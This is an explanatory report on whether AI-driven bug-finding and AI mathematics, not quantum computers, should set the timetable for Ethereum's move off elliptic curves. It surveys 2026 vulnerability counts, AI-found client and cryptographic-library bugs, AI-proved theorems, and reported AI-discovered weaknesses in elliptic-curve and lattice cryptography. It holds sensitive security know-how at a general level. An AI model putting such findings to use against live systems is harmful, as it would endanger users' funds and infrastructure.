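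Vitalik Buterin's public warnings became more urgent during 2025. In August he cited forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that gave about a 20% chance of quantum computers breaking today's cryptography before the end of 2030, with a median date of 2040. In November he warned that quantum computers might break elliptic curves before the 2028 US presidential election. The foundation's planning assumption of 2030 is later than the 2028 date but ten years earlier than the Metaculus median.

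Governments have mostly chosen dates in the early to mid-2030s. A draft from NIST, the US standards agency, would discourage public-key cryptography with about 112 bits of security after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. Ethereum's curves offer about 128 bits, so 2035 is the more relevant date for them. The most sensitive US federal systems must replace their methods for agreeing on encryption keys by the end of 2030 and their digital signatures by the end of 2031. The European Union has asked member states for national plans by the end of 2026.

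These rules do not bind Ethereum, whose target of December 2029 is earlier than the US deadlines. The official dates are weak evidence of when governments expect a working machine, because governments also have to allow for how slowly large organisations replace cryptography. Heffernan, whose company publishes post-quantum software, reports that about 70% of browser traffic to the internet company Cloudflare uses post-quantum protection, but only about 15% of the website servers behind Cloudflare do.

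## What does AI bug-finding in production software show?

The Ethereum Foundation's case that AI, not quantum hardware, sets the pace of its cryptographic migration starts with AI's ability to find software bugs. Basis Desk's account of Wedderburn's post mentions "automated vulnerability discovery in production codebases" but names no program, bug or AI model. Readers can still test the claim against the public record for 2026 and the foundation's own experience. By July, its security team was already using AI agents to find flaws in Ethereum's software.

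AI's record in production software is strong evidence that it has made bugs much easier to find. The record is weaker evidence for replacing elliptic curves, because a bug in a program does not weaken the curve the program uses.

### The record for 2026

Researchers list publicly known software flaws in a shared catalogue, where each gets a CVE number. On 13 November the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026, as Cornelißen reports in *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker counted 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers said that AI-assisted searching accounted for "a majority of what we're seeing".

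Microsoft's figures rose even faster, from about 100 flaws fixed per month a year ago to more than 1,400 in October 2026. That month's total exceeded the total for all of 2020, Microsoft's previous record year (Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). At least 78 of the flaws were critical, and attackers were already exploiting one. Microsoft credits language models for the volume. It fixed another 1,093 in November, which brought the year's total above 5,100 (Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

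Abdullahi argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) that, with so many entries, security teams need to know which flaws attackers use. VulnCheck says attackers exploit about 1.4% of them, and that this share has been stable. Since the total has more than doubled, a stable share means the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too, from under 700 to about 1,400.

Google's analysts count far fewer exploited flaws but also see an increase, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. They attribute the rise mainly to attackers who quickly learn to exploit flaws that vendors have already patched, possibly with help from AI. Ethereum's client software is open source and thousands of operators install updates in their own time, so a published fix can alert attackers while some validators are still running the old version.

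Some evidence also suggests that defenders have gained more from AI so far. In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 1% of the flaws AI had discovered, and one of its researchers said AI was helping vulnerability research more than exploitation (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to search critical software for flaws. Anthropic itself reports some of the flaws in open-source software and keeps a public ledger of them. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, with 5,087 marked as disclosed and 217 as fixed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

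Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck concluded that Glasswing was overwhelming the volunteers and staff who maintain the software, as Poireault reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Garrity's post, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), compares the 217 fixes with 37,966 findings. That comparison is too harsh because the larger number counts everything the model flagged. Outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of those findings, and they confirmed 6,009, or 94%.

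The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, as Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026). It may undercount open-source fixes too. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave the same total of 5,087 flaws, across 680 projects, but put the number of confirmed patches at 629, which is still only about one in eight.

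Some reports also waste maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities.

Anthropic is nevertheless shortening the time maintainers have before it publishes a flaw's details, from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest (Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). An Ethereum client team can probably release a patch in 30 days, but nobody could replace the network's signatures in that time.

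### Flaws in Ethereum's software

The foundation's Protocol Security team has run groups of AI agents against the network's systems software, cryptographic code and smart contracts. One flaw they found, now public, was in gossipsub, part of the networking software that validators' clients use to exchange messages. It would have let someone crash the software remotely. Baxevanis (2026) reports in *The triage is the product* that the developers have fixed it. Such a crash threatens the network's availability but does not expose private keys.

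Baxevanis was more surprised by how much work it took to separate real bugs from convincing false ones than by the agents finding bugs. Some agents propose a specific way the code might fail, others try to make it fail, and others recheck the result. The team accepts a finding only if someone else can run a test that reproduces the failure in the real code. Most candidates are wrong, duplicated or out of scope. For example, an agent may report a crash that happens only in a version of the program developers use for testing.

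The team has not published its success rate, but Baxevanis says it varies greatly between targets. Almost no candidates survive in mature, heavily audited code, while more do in code that fewer people have examined.

Octane Security, an outside company, used its AI tool to find a potentially more disruptive bug, a high-severity flaw in Nethermind, a client that nearly 40% of Ethereum's validators use. An attacker could have caused those validators to miss blocks, according to DL News' *AI-powered audit uncovers 'high-severity' bug in Ethereum software*. Nethermind's developers fixed the flaw before anyone exploited it.

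Octane found the flaw around the time of an audit contest before Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade in 2025. It worked with a researcher known as Guhu, who reviewed the possible bugs the AI flagged. DL News reported that they submitted 17 issues, including nine considered severe, and that client teams fixed 16. Octane sells the tool, so it has reason to stress how serious the bugs were. The client teams' fixes are better evidence that most were real.

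AI has also found bugs in cryptographic libraries. zkSecurity, which audits cryptographic software, reports in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* that its AI-assisted searches found real vulnerabilities in Cloudflare's CIRCL library. Its AI auditor also found a critical bug in OpenVM, software for producing SNARKs of ordinary computer programs. Chaliasos and Pham (2026) explain in *AI meets Cryptography 2* that the bug could have let someone prove false statements to applications that relied on one particular library. OpenVM's developers fixed it in version 1.6.0, and as far as zkSecurity knows, everyone building on OpenVM has upgraded.

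### Would replacing elliptic curves have helped?

None of these bugs made it easier to compute a private key from a public one. The OpenVM bug came closest to involving the curves themselves, because it was in a library that checks an elliptic-curve calculation. The library failed to check one of its inputs properly. The discovery did not weaken the curve, and a software update fixed the bug, as one had fixed the Besu bug in 2025.

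The migration would have made no difference to the gossipsub or Nethermind bugs. It could remove some other errors, though, because developers can eventually delete code that no longer has a purpose.

| Problem | Where the fault was | Would moving off elliptic curves remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| gossipsub crash | Networking code | No |
| Nethermind flaw | Client software | No |
| OpenVM flaw | A library for elliptic-curve calculations | Yes, for applications that stop using the library, but the replacement could have bugs of its own |
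| Badly completed SNARK setups | The preparation of a proof system | Yes, for applications that move to hash-based proofs, which need no secret setup |

The last row comes from real attacks. zkSecurity describes the first two known exploits of live systems based on zero-knowledge proofs, both in 2026. In one, well-meaning hackers rescued about $1.5 million, and in the other a thief took 5 ether. In both cases, developers had not completed the secret setup correctly, and the attackers needed no new cryptography.

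Hash-based proofs would rule out that mistake. But these systems belong to applications, which the foundation's three-part plan does not cover. Developers can also correct a bad setup without abandoning elliptic curves. Bugs alone are therefore a poor reason to replace the whole network's cryptography.

### From finding bugs to breaking codes

Bug-finding is still some evidence of how quickly AI is improving at technical work. Microsoft's fixes rose from 100 a month to more than 1,400. That number also depends on how much companies spend on searching, but the rise is hard to explain without a large gain in AI's abilities.

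A logic bug makes a program break the rules it should follow, without necessarily crashing it. Traditional automated tools mostly look for crashes and similar failures, so they often miss logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. This suggests that much of the skill is in the models themselves. If so, each new model could make everyone better at finding bugs, including attackers who have no specialised tools.

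zkSecurity puts more weight on specialised tools. It argues that teams protecting critical cryptographic code need systems that experts constantly update. Anthropic sells general models and zkSecurity sells a specialised auditor, so each has a commercial interest in its own conclusion.

The step from finding bugs to breaking elliptic curves is much bigger. Almost every large program has bugs, so a search will usually find something, and a computer can quickly check whether a suspected bug is real. A curve might have no weakness that makes an attack practical, and then even an excellent AI mathematician would find nothing. Baxevanis's experience with heavily audited code suggests that AI finds much less where experts have already looked hard, and mathematicians have studied elliptic curves for decades.

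But professionals had also searched Microsoft's software for decades, and AI still helped find thousands of flaws in it. The comparison is imperfect, because Windows is a huge program that changes every month, while the equation behind an Ethereum account is one line long and never changes.

AI skill also transfers unevenly, even between two bug-finding tasks. Baxevanis cites the researcher Stanislav Fort, who found that a model can work out a complete attack on one program and then fail at basic analysis of another. The bug figures should probably make someone who had never worried about AI and cryptanalysis somewhat more worried, but evidence of AI solving hard problems in mathematics is much more relevant to whether the curves are safe.

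### New code is an easier target

The bug evidence bears more directly on how Ethereum carries out the migration. Client teams, wallet makers and application developers will have to write a lot of new cryptographic code to a deadline. For a while, that code will be less examined, and Baxevanis's agents found more bugs in less-examined code.

Specialised cryptographic code used to have what zkSecurity calls "accidental shelter", because few attackers understood it and simpler programs often held more money. AI makes unfamiliar code quicker to understand, so attackers can now try projects that would once have taken them weeks of expert work. Even an unreliable model can help them if each attempt is cheap to run, since they need only one success.

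The rise in successful attacks on cryptocurrency projects is consistent with this. The security company PeckShield counted 16 hacks in January 2026, around 40 a month from April to June, and a record 50 in August. Losses in August were $136 million, about half of July's. zkSecurity interprets the pattern as more frequent attacks on smaller targets and attributes much of it to AI. But the counts don't show how attackers found the flaws, so they can't establish how much of the increase was due to AI.

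Old code is vulnerable too. In June, two thefts each took about $2.2 million from Aztec Connect, a retired rollup on Ethereum. One exploited a mistake in a contract and the other a mistake in the proof system's code. If the migration leaves old contracts running beside new ones, developers will have to look after both.

Expert review does not always catch such mistakes. DL News reported that a bug in AI-generated code cost users of the lending service Moonwell nearly $2.7 million in early 2026. A Moonwell engineer said the code had passed an outside audit.

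The foundation's two kinds of evidence therefore support different timetables. Ethereum should replace elliptic curves quickly if AI might soon break them, but if AI can find bugs in almost any new code, developers should spend longer testing the replacement before they trust it with people's money. The foundation's larger security team is a sensible way to reduce this conflict, but it can't remove it.

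### What defenders can do

Ethereum's developers can use the same models as attackers, and use them first. A bug they find before release has never put money at risk. The Fusaka contest followed this approach, and developers could search the new signature code repeatedly as better models appear. Anthropic does something similar with its own systems and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in them.

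AI review will still miss bugs. zkSecurity's AI auditors overlooked some that its staff found later. Baxevanis warns that agents are poor at finding bugs that appear only when individually valid steps happen in the wrong order, and the team uses separate testing tools to search for them. Order will matter at many points in the migration, such as when a validator registers a new key and retires the old one.

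Machine-checked proofs offer stronger protection than tests, which show only that a program works on the inputs someone tried. With formal verification, developers state a precise property, such as "this program never accepts a point that is off the curve", and a computer checks a proof that it holds for every possible input. A correct proof of that property would have ruled out the Besu bug. Galois, a formal verification company, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that critical software needs proofs because finding bugs faster is not enough. AI also makes proofs easier to write, since models can draft definitions and fill in routine steps.

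But a proof covers only the property that was proved. Developers can leave out an important requirement or prove something weaker than they intended. They can also prove a simplified model of a program correct and then deploy code that behaves differently. Baxevanis's team found that more bugs got through in formally verified code than in mature, heavily audited code, partly because of this gap.

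Formal verification also leaves open whether discrete logarithms are hard to compute, which ECDSA's security depends on. A proof that wallet software follows the ECDSA rules can assure users that the software creates and checks signatures correctly. If someone found a fast way to compute discrete logarithms, the proof would still be valid, but a thief could forge signatures that the software would accept.

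## Does AI progress in mathematics threaten elliptic curves?

In the autumn of 2026, AI models proved or helped to prove several famous mathematical results. None of them provides a faster way to compute an Ethereum private key. The mathematics that the Ethereum Foundation cited in November is evidence of what AI can do. It makes a future attack on elliptic curves more plausible but does not show that one exists.

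More direct evidence came in December, after the foundation's post, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of today's cryptography. The New York Times reported that the weaknesses involved elliptic curves, but nobody has said publicly which curves.

| Result | Date in 2026 | What it established | Does it help to attack elliptic curves? |
|---|---|---|---|
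| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | How closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution | No |
| VP ≠ VNP | 23 November | One type of calculation has no shortcut | No |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | 6 October | Solutions or progress on 372 problems | Nobody has reported one that does |
| Faster multiplication and Fourier transforms | 6 October and 24 November | Fewer steps for very large inputs | Not in practice at 256 bits |

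### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ..., extended to complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part). In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from a well-understood set, all inputs that make the function zero have a real part of exactly 1/2.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard formula predicts about 78,627. The hypothesis guarantees that the error at this size is no more than about 550.

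In about three months, AI went from failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis to proving a weaker version of it. In August, Anthropic reported the failed attempt, by an unreleased version of its Claude model. The model did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros are where Riemann expected, up from a previous record of 41.6%. By October, AI had proved that every zero is at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where zeros can occur. Human experts were able to work through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

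On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it a day later. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they compared Alpöge's theorem with an established formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written programs checked the proof.

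There is no paper setting out the claimed proof. Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a collection of mathematicians' reactions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

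The speed surprised forecasters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, pointed out that a week earlier they had expected a proof in 2035 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

### Why the Riemann proof gives no attack

The cryptographer Sophie Schmieg says the proof means "nothing at all" for cryptography. Her Key Material blog post, *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), explains where primes do matter. Software that creates keys for RSA, an older public-key scheme, tries random large numbers until it finds primes. Programmers can use the prime number theorem, proved in 1896, to estimate how many tries this will take. The Riemann hypothesis only makes that estimate more precise.

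Attackers also did not need to wait for a proof. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and an algorithm that relies on it runs just as well before anyone proves it. If the hypothesis led to a fast way to compute discrete logarithms, somebody could have tried it decades ago. The new ideas in the proof may be useful elsewhere, but it is too early to know.

Elliptic curves have a Riemann hypothesis of their own, which Helmut Hasse proved in the 1930s, half a century before anyone used the curves in cryptography. It applies to curves whose arithmetic uses only remainders after division by a prime p. Hasse showed that the number of points on such a curve differs from p + 1 by at most 2√p. The toy curve, where p is 17, has 19 points, which is within the permitted range of 10 to 26.

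Each curve has its own zeta function, which connects it to Riemann's conjecture. For the toy curve, the zeros come from the equation 1 + T + 17T² = 0, where the coefficient of T is the number of points minus (p + 1), or 19 − 18 = 1. Both solutions have an absolute value of 1/√17. If we write T as 17^(−s), this means that s has a real part of 1/2, as in Riemann's conjecture.

None of this helps a thief. Hasse's theorem limits how many points a curve can have, but the exact number for secp256k1 is already public and doesn't reveal anyone's private key.

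At least one published theorem connects the generalised Riemann hypothesis with elliptic-curve cryptography. In *Do All Elliptic Curves of the Same Order Have the Same Difficulty of Discrete Log?*, Jao, Miller and Venkatesan (2005) assumed the hypothesis and showed that the discrete logarithm problem is essentially equally difficult on all curves of the same order over the same finite field. Alpöge also announced a proof of a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis. If that proof covers the form the theorem needs, the theorem no longer depends on an assumption, but it would still leave open how difficult the problem is.

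### VP ≠ VNP, a limit on computation

On the day of the foundation's post, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses the proofs. The conjecture compares two formulas for a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.

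Written out in full, each formula has about 2.4 billion billion terms for a 20-by-20 grid. A well-known shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand operations. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, since the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

VP ≠ VNP doesn't help an attacker, who needs a shortcut for computing discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. It rules out a shortcut for a different problem, computing permanents. It doesn't protect the curves either, because researchers think permanents are much harder to compute than discrete logarithms. A large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms quickly, but researchers don't expect it to compute permanents quickly.

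But elliptic-curve cryptography lacks a proof that no shortcut exists. A general proof that discrete logarithms are hard would also have to settle P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far. AI mathematics could therefore eventually strengthen the case for some cryptography as well as break some of it. Ethereum's developers can hardly plan around that, since the proof they would want is harder than the one AI has just found.

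### 722 manuscripts and a faster way to multiply

OpenAI's release on 6 October was much broader. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026).

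Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore made progress on about one in eleven. Alpöge's proof took months of expert guidance, so the two cases show different abilities. A company can now cheaply put thousands of hard questions to a model, possibly including questions about cryptography. But OpenAI's model failed on most of its problems, so a strong model will not necessarily solve a given problem.

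On the same day, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers and compute the Fourier transform in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the size of the input (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). The Fourier transform splits a signal into frequencies and has many uses in computing. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Maier, 2026) reports that in late November OpenAI proved that the transform can be computed in about n times the square root of log n operations in the standard model, and that no method can do better.

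These algorithms make no practical difference to a 256-bit curve. A modern processor splits a 256-bit number into four pieces and can multiply two of these numbers with sixteen small multiplications. Methods whose running time grows more slowly with the length of the numbers usually have large overheads, so they are faster only for much bigger numbers.

Faster arithmetic would not help an attacker much. Making each step of an attack ten times faster removes only a little over three of secp256k1's 128 bits of security. Shor's algorithm uses a quantum version of the Fourier transform, which accounts for very little of the algorithm's computation.

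Even so, the multiplication result is the closest parallel to breaking elliptic curves. AI's results on the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP confirmed what mathematicians mostly expected. But they had also widely believed that n log n was the best possible for multiplication, as David Harvey, who helped to find the first n log n method, explained in a note that October, and AI proved them wrong. Confidence in elliptic curves also rests on a belief that no faster method exists. The improvement in multiplication was tiny, though, and an equally small improvement in attacks on curves would leave Ethereum's accounts safe.

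### From proving theorems to breaking curves

There are good reasons to think some of this ability carries over to cryptanalysis. An attack on elliptic curves would probably come from number theory, which is also the field of the Riemann proof. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind that proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitively test. Finding discrete logarithms fits that description, because a computer can check a proposed private key in a fraction of a second.

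An attack would not even have to be understandable, because a thief needs only a program that produces private keys. Mathematicians are dissatisfied with 17 million lines of Lean because they also want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

But the Riemann hypothesis was very probably true, so it was reasonable to expect a proof, whereas a well-chosen 256-bit curve may have no practical weakness for AI to find. The foundation's evidence is therefore much more relevant to how soon researchers would find a weakness than to whether one exists.

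Hurst sees an advantage in faster discovery. For many public-key schemes, cryptographers can prove that breaking the scheme efficiently would solve a particular mathematical problem, but they don't know how hard that problem is. AI-assisted mathematics can help them learn where their confidence is justified and where they need better designs.

### The origin of the US standard curves

One AI discovery from October counts in favour of elliptic curves. The NSA supplied the "seeds", long unexplained numbers, that a US standard adopted in 2000 uses to derive several widely used curves. One of these curves, P-256, protects much of the web's traffic. Some people suspected the agency had chosen the seeds to hide a backdoor.

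The standard runs each seed through a hash function to get part of the curve's equation, which should stop a designer from picking a convenient one. But if the NSA had known of a secret weakness that affects one curve in a billion, it could have tried billions of seeds until one produced a weak curve, and the result would have looked random to everyone else.

Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the origin of the seeds in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Earlier searchers had followed an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and described it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*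 (2026).

Seeds that came from such an ordinary process are much less likely to be the result of a long, deliberate search, so a backdoor is now much less plausible. The finding has little direct effect on Ethereum's accounts, because their curve, secp256k1, never had a seed. Its equation is y² = x³ + 7, and such small, simple numbers give a designer few choices. Indirectly, the finding removes one reason to suspect that the NSA knew of a secret class of weak curves in the 1990s.

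An honestly chosen curve can still have a weakness that nobody knew about at the time. Valsorda's December warning about 256-bit curves covered P-256, less than two months after the discovery about its seed.

### What a faster attack would have to use

Mathematicians cannot prove that elliptic curves are secure, but they can rule out fast attacks of one broad kind. *Lower Bounds for Discrete Logarithms and Related Problems* (Victor Shoup, 1997) does this for attackers who can add and subtract points but ignore everything else about the curve, such as the points' coordinates. On an ordinary computer, any such attack on a curve with n points needs about √n steps if n is prime, as it is for secp256k1.

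The proof replaces each point with a random label. The attacker starts with the labels of G and the public key xG, where x is the unknown private key. A helper that knows which point each label represents adds or subtracts any two labelled points on request and returns the label of the result. Every point the attacker can make this way has the form (a + bx)G, where the attacker knows a and b.

Because the labels are random, the attacker learns something useful only when two different formulas produce the same label. The formulas 3 + 2x and 7 + x, for example, agree only when x is 4. Two different formulas agree for at most one value of x, so each pair of labels can expose at most one possible private key.

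An attacker with m labels has m(m − 1)/2 pairs. On the toy curve with 19 points, five labels make ten pairs, which cover at most ten of the 19 possible keys. On secp256k1, even 2^100 labels make only about 2^199 pairs. The attacker's chance of success would be about 1 in 2^57, or one in 140 million billion. That chance becomes substantial only when the number of labels approaches 2^128.

Shoup's theorem shows that a much faster attack on ordinary computers would have to use some special structure of the curve. If the method in October's Bochum preprint does beat the square-root bound on sufficiently large curves, it must use such structure. The theorem does not prove that real curves are secure, because real attackers can see the coordinates, and it does not cover quantum computers.

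Special structure can make discrete logarithms much easier to compute. Shoup's bound also applies when numbers are multiplied and only the remainder after division by a large prime is kept. But attackers can exploit familiar properties of whole numbers in that setting, so keys need about 3,072 bits to match the protection of 256-bit elliptic-curve keys. Elliptic curves became popular largely because nobody knew how to exploit their structure similarly.

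Some curves have structure that attackers can use. In the 1990s researchers found several types that are far weaker than their size suggests, and designers now test for them. A "well-chosen" curve is one that passes these tests. The curve secp256k1 has a harmless-looking symmetry that makes the best-known attack about 1.7 times faster, which reduces its security by less than one bit. BN254 has additional structure because its users need an operation that ordinary signatures don't need.

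### Forty years of curves and the collapse of SIKE

Victor Miller and Neal Koblitz independently proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985. In the 41 years since, nobody has published a practical attack on a well-chosen 256-bit curve, even though anyone who could compute private keys could now take billions of dollars from blockchains. This record is the strongest public evidence that the curves are secure, although a government that found an attack might keep it secret.

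SIKE shows that a cryptographic scheme can fail with little warning. It was a quantum-resistant scheme for agreeing on encryption keys, based on a 2011 proposal called SIDH. In July 2022 NIST kept it as a candidate for post-quantum standardization. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2022). Their attack recovered a key at SIKE's lowest official security level in about an hour, using one core of an ordinary computer.

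SIKE's designers had intended that level to be about as hard to break as a good 128-bit cipher. Its security did not decline gradually from 128 bits to 110 and then 80, which would have given users time to leave. The researchers relied on a theorem from 1997, older than SIKE, that no one had publicly applied to the scheme.

That detail may matter more now than it did in 2022 because of AI. Few people know several distant areas of mathematics well enough to notice that a theorem in one breaks a scheme in another. A language model is trained on far more of the literature than any person can read, and Nuccio's comment about 50 years of number theory suggests that Claude was able to combine much of it.

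SIKE is only partly comparable to Ethereum's curves, and the attack on it did not weaken secp256k1. SIKE used elliptic curves, but its security depended on the difficulty of finding a hidden map between two curves rather than on discrete logarithms. The attack also needed extra information that SIKE users had to publish, and ECDSA users publish nothing equivalent.

SIKE was also only 11 years old, and fewer people had studied the mathematical problem behind it. Ethereum's curves have been studied for much longer, so a sudden break is less likely. But that history is weaker evidence of security if AI can do decades' worth of searching for attacks in a few months. An AI search that found no attack would be new evidence that the curves are secure, provided the company that ran it published the result.

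### The weaknesses that AI companies reported in December

At least two companies have run such searches. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that each company had independently found flaws in certain cryptographic methods used online, while testing unreleased models. The flaws are as old as the methods and lie in their mathematics rather than in any program, so they differ from the software bugs AI has found.

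According to the New York Times, the weakness concerns elliptic curves, and Anthropic had known about it since at least October. OpenAI replicated it in November, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026). If those dates are right, Anthropic knew of the weakness when the Riemann proof appeared, and perhaps even when it published the reassuring discovery about the seeds.

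According to *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* (Stone, 2026), the newspaper could not determine how severe the weakness is, and one of its sources said that only a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography appeared exposed. "Weaker" could mean smaller curves or curves with some special structure. A weakness limited to certain curves is easy to imagine, because Shoup's theorem implies that any attack faster than square-root time must exploit structure, and different curves have different structure.

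People briefed privately have not cleared up the uncertainty. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal". He advised people to assume that it concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves, according to Tsai. That is broader than the newspaper's report, but he may have been advising caution rather than describing the discovery.

Anthropic and OpenAI say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. This is some evidence that they take the discovery seriously, since a migration takes money and staff time. It is weaker evidence about Ethereum's curves, because a company might replace all its older cryptography even if only part of it had a problem.

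No company or agency has said that secp256k1 is affected. Stone reports that only BN254 has been publicly called insecure, by the Ethereum Foundation in December.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have paused their AI research into breaking cryptography at the US government's request, according to Axios and Reuters reports discussed in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The pause may delay further discoveries at the three companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI point out that other countries also have AI laboratories.

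## Why did the foundation call the BN254 curve insecure in December 2026?

On 6 December 2026, two weeks after Wedderburn's post, Ethereum Foundation researchers Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso told people to treat the elliptic curve BN254 as insecure, even against ordinary computers. Many applications on Ethereum use this curve to check SNARKs. Cryptographers had known since 2016 that BN254 was much weaker than its designers intended, so the researchers had good reason for caution. Why they acted that week is less clear, because nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical attack.

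### Drake's remarks on 2 December

On 2 December, Drake forecast that AI could expose non-quantum weaknesses within months. He was concerned about "algebraic" cryptography more widely, which includes elliptic curves and lattices. According to EconoTimes, he put RSA first among the major targets, followed by systems based on discrete logarithms, either on elliptic curves or in finite fields (number systems with a limited set of values).

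EconoTimes connected his remarks with a result from Anthropic about lattices, which it described as beyond practical use. The news had leaked after Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Scott Aaronson that recounts this. DeBono did not have to break the hash function, because a hash only hides an input that is hard to guess, such as a random key.

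Anthropic confirmed the result on 30 November. Reuters reported that an algorithm Anthropic developed had lowered the company's "long-term confidence" in two major post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-KEM helps create encryption keys, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both rely on structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic patterns make the cryptography faster.

The algorithm needs a quantum computer. Anthropic claimed that for certain structured lattices the algorithm's running time is "quasi-polynomial", meaning it grows much more slowly than exponentially as the lattice gets larger. For a problem of size 1,024, an exponential formula such as 2^n gives a 309-digit number, while a quasi-polynomial one such as n^(log n) gives a 31-digit number.

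That improvement does not carry over to the standards in use. The speed-up appears as each component of the lattice grows, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, some of whom Anthropic had briefed two weeks earlier. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the components at a fixed size and add more of them to increase security. Against these standards, the new algorithm needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far from feasible. It would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography.

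It is unclear how much of the result AI produced, because CIRG does not describe how Anthropic divided the work between its researchers and its models. A Slashdot headline credited Anthropic's AI with finding the crack, but Reuters credited the company.

The lattice result only weakly supports Drake's prediction. He expected weaknesses that ordinary computers could exploit, but Anthropic told the cryptographers it had found no improvement in such attacks on any mainstream lattice system. Ethereum's present signatures also do not use lattices. The result does fit his broader argument about algebraic cryptography, because CIRG attributes the speed-up to the lattices' algebraic structure. CIRG also mentions a separate development closer to his prediction, in which researchers used a recent OpenAI result in complexity theory to design slightly faster attacks that ordinary computers can run against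 structured lattices.

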